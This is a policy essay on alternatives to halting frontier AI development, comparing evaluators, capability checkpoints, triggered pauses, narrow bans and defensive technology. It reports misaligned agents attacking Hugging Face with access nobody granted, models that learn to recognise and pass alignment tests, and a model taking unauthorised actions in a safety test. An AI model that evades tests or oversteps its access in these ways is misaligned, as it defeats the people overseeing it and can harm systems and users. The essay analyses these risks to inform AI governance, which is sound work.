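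Polarisation has begun but is far from complete. Sanders is a socialist, Trump rejects his approach, and Democrats account for much of the rise in environmental concern about AI. Yet Sanders shared a conference with Bannon in September, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of 10 House members asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight. The majority Gallup found in favour of safety rules included most Republicans. The party line on a pause may depend on whether Trump changes his mind, and he has already signed an order setting up voluntary government access to models before release.

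Extremism is rarer but has appeared. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had left and that it remained committed to non-violence. A single serious attack could discredit thousands of peaceful campaigners, and people who expect everyone to die may be tempted to think anything is justified. Movement leaders can reduce this danger by condemning violence clearly and early.

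Opposition to AI can also backfire by attracting people to the technology. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, partly by getting many of its builders interested in it. Warnings about AI led Musk both to fund safety research and to help develop the technology. In January 2015, days after FLI published an earlier letter calling for research on safe AI, he gave FLI $10 million for that research. By the end of the year he had helped found OpenAI.

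Warnings about AI have brought money and talent to safety work, but also to the race to develop AI. The balance seems to have improved since July 2026, because legislators and laboratory staff are now asking for limits as well as research. Much of this change is due to the attack on Hugging Face, which had more effect in ten weeks than the open letters had in three years. Campaigners contributed by having arguments, contacts and draft definitions ready when it happened.

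## What could reduce the danger without a halt?

No government has halted AI development, so anyone who fears a takeover also has to consider what else might prevent one. Some proposals would let companies keep building more capable models under certain conditions. Others would ban only the riskiest uses of AI, or make society harder to attack. These proposals matter to supporters of a halt too, because a halt is justified only if no option with fewer drawbacks would remove as much of the danger.

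### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan, published in September, has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with countries such as China. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying model alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

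The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would examine a company's finished products and how it trains its models, check whether it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. This could ease the prisoner's dilemma among companies, because each would have better evidence that its rivals were keeping their promises.

Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

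OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of a few months could make a report useless, because the company might already have replaced the model it describes.

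Banking also shows the limits of this approach. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had legal powers over it. METR can warn the public, but it has no power to make Anthropic do anything, so somebody else would have to act on its warnings.

Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The payment is the more direct conflict of interest, since Accenture could lose a valuable contract by displeasing its client. As a partial remedy, Anthropic has proposed a rating and assignment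 system that would keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The US government has endorsed outside evaluation without requiring it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that Trump and six companies signed in September. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can still choose who examines it and how.

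### Capability checkpoints

Evaluators' findings matter more if a rule specifies what must happen next. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how a capability checkpoint might work. If a model could break into software on its own at a certain rate, for example, its developer would have to meet specified alignment standards before developing or releasing it further.

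In November, Amodei proposed putting such checkpoints into law. A government agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or release of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests no values for the thresholds. Checkpoints would keep up with better algorithms more easily than a compute threshold, because they depend on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it.

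Their weakness is the test of alignment. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, and that a test catches 80% of these while wrongly failing 5% of the others. Among the models that pass, the share that are misaligned is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

If misaligned models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, the share of misaligned models among those that pass rises to about 9%, barely below the original 10%. The test would then do almost nothing except make people trust the models that passed. Checkpoints therefore need research into better tests and a regulator willing to admit when tests have stopped working.

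Other company heads supported Amodei but proposed different measures. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI and said companies need not wait for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-wide body to test models before release, and that Musk suggested competitors review one another's models. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

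Checks before release help against misuse by customers, but they may come too late to prevent a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. Amodei's November proposal deals with this better because it would also require companies to assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.

Companies that agree to slow down could also break American competition law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever their purpose, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that if an agreement to slow down were one of these, a safety motive would probably not make it legal. Companies would take less legal risk by funding research together while setting their own timetables, but they would still be racing each other. They would need the government to mediate or change the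 law before they could agree on a slower pace without that risk.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei agrees that voluntary rules are not enough because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. But he defends staying at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's progress also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

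### A short pause with a trigger

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which development has to stop. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a trigger that applies to each model separately. Whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have studied the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

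Forethought, a research organisation, has outlined a single pause for the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts, guided by AI tests and economic indicators, would declare when the explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to respond by stopping frontier development for one month and holding an international convention. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

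This would cost the United States little. One month is between a seventh and a third of its measured lead over China. At METR's current trend, the time horizon would otherwise have grown by a factor of

2^(1 / 3.6) ≈ 1.2

The pause is too short for much alignment research, so its value depends almost entirely on what the convention agrees on. Diplomats needed more than a decade to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Forethought expects countries to do much of the drafting beforehand and would let the AI convention extend the pause if it needed more time.

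Deciding when to begin is harder. A commenter on the proposal worried that the panel might declare an explosion that was not happening, or that everyone might wait for one and ignore dangers that built up gradually. The panel is supposed to act before there is a serious risk of takeover, but AI already does a growing share of AI research, and some experts would say the moment has passed. A commitment made now would still be useful, because without one, governments would have to start negotiating after the warning came.

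### A joint international project

Countries could also stop racing by building advanced AI together. In 2023 Miotti and two colleagues proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems. With no competitor, it would have less reason to skip safety tests. Scientists from every member country would work inside it, so their governments would know what it was building.

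But the consortium would have to prevent everyone else from building such systems, which would require the same inspections as a halt. It could also make some dangers worse. Members could use what they learned to start their own projects at home, and whoever controlled the consortium might control superintelligence. The consortium could still build a misaligned system if nobody had solved alignment.

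The failed attempt to put nuclear technology under international control is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own and manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States offered to give up its bombs once controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An American government with a large lead in AI would face the same question of when to give up that lead.

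Countries could share safety research more easily if they did not also have to share a frontier model. IFP recommends that national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and verification technology. This work would produce tools that a later agreement could use, though it would not end the race.

### Defence before capability

Bostrom has long argued that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. To guard against a takeover, this means removing what a rogue AI system would need. Engineers could repair flaws in important software, which would leave the system fewer computers to copy itself to, and laboratories could screen DNA orders, which would make it harder for the system to have a pathogen made.

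Anthropic tried this approach with software in 2026. It gave its best hacking models to selected organisations, about fifty at first according to Perez, so that they could find flaws before attackers did. But somebody still has to fix the flaws the models find. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

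Better defences might well have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began with exposed credentials. They would do less against a superintelligence, which could find weaknesses no defender had thought of or persuade people to let it in. Defenders also need capable models, which can be dangerous themselves. For example, Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for defenders, took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's test.

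Even so, this is one of the easiest alternatives to support, because secure software and protection against disease are worth having even if no AI system ever attempts a takeover. Each country can also start without its rivals' agreement.

### Narrow bans

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would most directly address the plot of the Terminator films. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A country would give up almost nothing by accepting such a ban unless it wanted an automatic launch system.

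A legal ban on AI control of launch systems would not keep out an AI system that broke in, since the agents at Hugging Face used access that nobody had granted them. Launch systems therefore also need physical separation from other networks. A false warning from an AI system could still lead a human officer to order a launch, so the ban should cover the systems that detect attacks, or at least require an independent check of their warnings.

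Another narrow ban would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without supervision. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that full recursive self-improvement has not yet happened. The difficulty is defining supervision. A person who approves a thousand changes a day without understanding them would technically comply with the rule but would not notice a dangerous change.

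Amodei would enforce the boundary with a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

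Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a full year would take a wait of

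60 × 365 / 126 ≈ 174 days

The true figure is probably higher, since each day of waiting gained less in the 60-day case than in the 14-day case. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so his proposed wait is too short to gain that much on its own.

Häggström (2026) is more scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. The comparison is fair for the 14-day wait, but a longer wait could give evaluators time to test a model before it helps build another.

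### Could safety work make things worse?

All these alternatives depend partly on safety work, which some philosophers argue could do more harm than good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

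1. AI will eventually fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety work makes AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that people should not do safety work on AI. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

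The third premise has some support. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align models, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract customers and investment.

Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety must be nearly perfect but always depends on fallible people and devices, whereas causing damage takes no precision. If people use AI for defence, its ability to protect may grow along with its ability to harm, but a catastrophe could still happen if the ability to harm got ahead even briefly.

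A simple example shows when the argument works. Suppose that a weak AI system has a 90% chance of causing a deadly accident, and that a stronger one built later would certainly kill everyone. Safety work cuts the chance of the early accident to 50% and the chance that the stronger system kills everyone to *q*. Let *s* be the chance that people respond to an early accident by never building the stronger system. Safety work then lowers the risk of extinction if

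*q* < (1 − 0.9*s*) / (1 − 0.5*s*)

If an accident would certainly make people stop, safety work is worthwhile only if it cuts the stronger system's risk from 100% to below 20%. If there is only a 10% chance that they would stop, cutting the risk to below 96% is enough. So the argument against safety work holds only if an early disaster would probably end dangerous development and safety work does little for stronger systems.

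Judging by 2026, people don't stop easily. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for only a little more than two weeks. The attack killed nobody, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might produce a much stronger reaction. But for a halt to work, every capable developer would have to stop for good, and some might conclude that only their competitor had been careless.

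Cappelen and colleagues make two concessions that weaken their case. They agree that it is right to save a village from a terrorist even if nobody can save the town and the city he will attack next, so safety work can be worthwhile when a later disaster is unavoidable. They also accept that if damage has an upper limit, their argument applies only until AI can do that much damage. Once a failure could kill everyone, postponing it gives people more years of life and makes the outcome no worse.

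Tamlyn Hunt gives a popular version of the argument in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt thinks that imperfect safety measures encourage companies to keep building, so development should pause. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, replied that safety research might still raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%. If companies will build AI anyway, that improvement is well worth having. If governments restrict development, safety work is less likely to help AI become more dangerous. The philosophers' argument is therefore a poor reason to stop working on safety, though it is a good reason not to treat progress on safety as permission to go faster.

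### Building the means to stop

Governments could also prepare now to halt AI development and decide later whether to go ahead. Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same tools as stopping it, such as chip tracking. A government can build these tools before it decides how dangerous AI is.

*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of IFP, calls for steps with little downside if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Perez would legally require operators to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where this is possible, and would let an authority order the companies that run the underlying infrastructure to cut the agent off in an emergency.

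Preparation would let governments bring AI chips under inspection faster. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to do this. If METR's trend held, AI systems' time horizon would roughly double in that period. Governments might need only weeks if they already knew where the chips were.

However, the means to stop AI could prevent a takeover only if somebody used them in time. Leaders might keep waiting for clearer evidence, and AI companies would have reasons to encourage them to wait. A trigger agreed in advance, like the one in Forethought's proposal, would make delay harder to excuse. Governments could also misuse the monitoring, so they should set legal limits on it before they build it.

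### How do the alternatives compare with a halt?

The table compares these approaches on the five conditions for a successful strategy. An approach that requires little sacrifice can be worthwhile even if the danger is small, so the first column shows how serious the danger has to be to justify each approach.

| Approach | Danger needed to justify it | Does it reach a takeover? | Can anyone make it hold? | Could it add danger? | Price |
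|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | High | Yes, if it starts in time | Only if the US and China both agree | Yes, if it fails or ends in a sudden jump | High |
| Evaluators and checkpoints | Moderate | Partly, if models cannot fool the tests | Yes within a country, by law | Some, through false confidence | Low to moderate |
| One-month pause with a trigger | Moderate | Only through the rules it leads to | Yes, while the US has a longer lead | Little | Low |
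| Joint project | High | Yes, if it solves alignment and others stop | At least as hard as a halt | Yes, by concentrating power and spreading knowledge | High |
| Defensive technology | Low | Partly, but weak against superintelligence | Yes, by any country | Some, because defenders need capable models | Low |
| Ban on AI nuclear launch | Low | Blocks one route | Yes, by each nuclear power | Very little | Very low |
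| Limit on self-improvement | Moderate | Partly, by gaining months | Within a country, with evaluators | Some, if less careful rivals catch up | Moderate |
| Building the means to halt | Low | Only if governments use them | Yes at home, partly abroad | Some, through misuse of monitoring | Low |

Governments could adopt several of the less drastic measures now, without waiting for a treaty. But all of them could miss a dangerous model that passes every test. A halt would prevent companies from building such a model even if nobody could tell it was dangerous. A checkpoint could do the same if regulators blocked every model above a certain capability until its developer proved it safe. No developer can prove that with today's tests, however, so a checkpoint this strict would amount to a halt.
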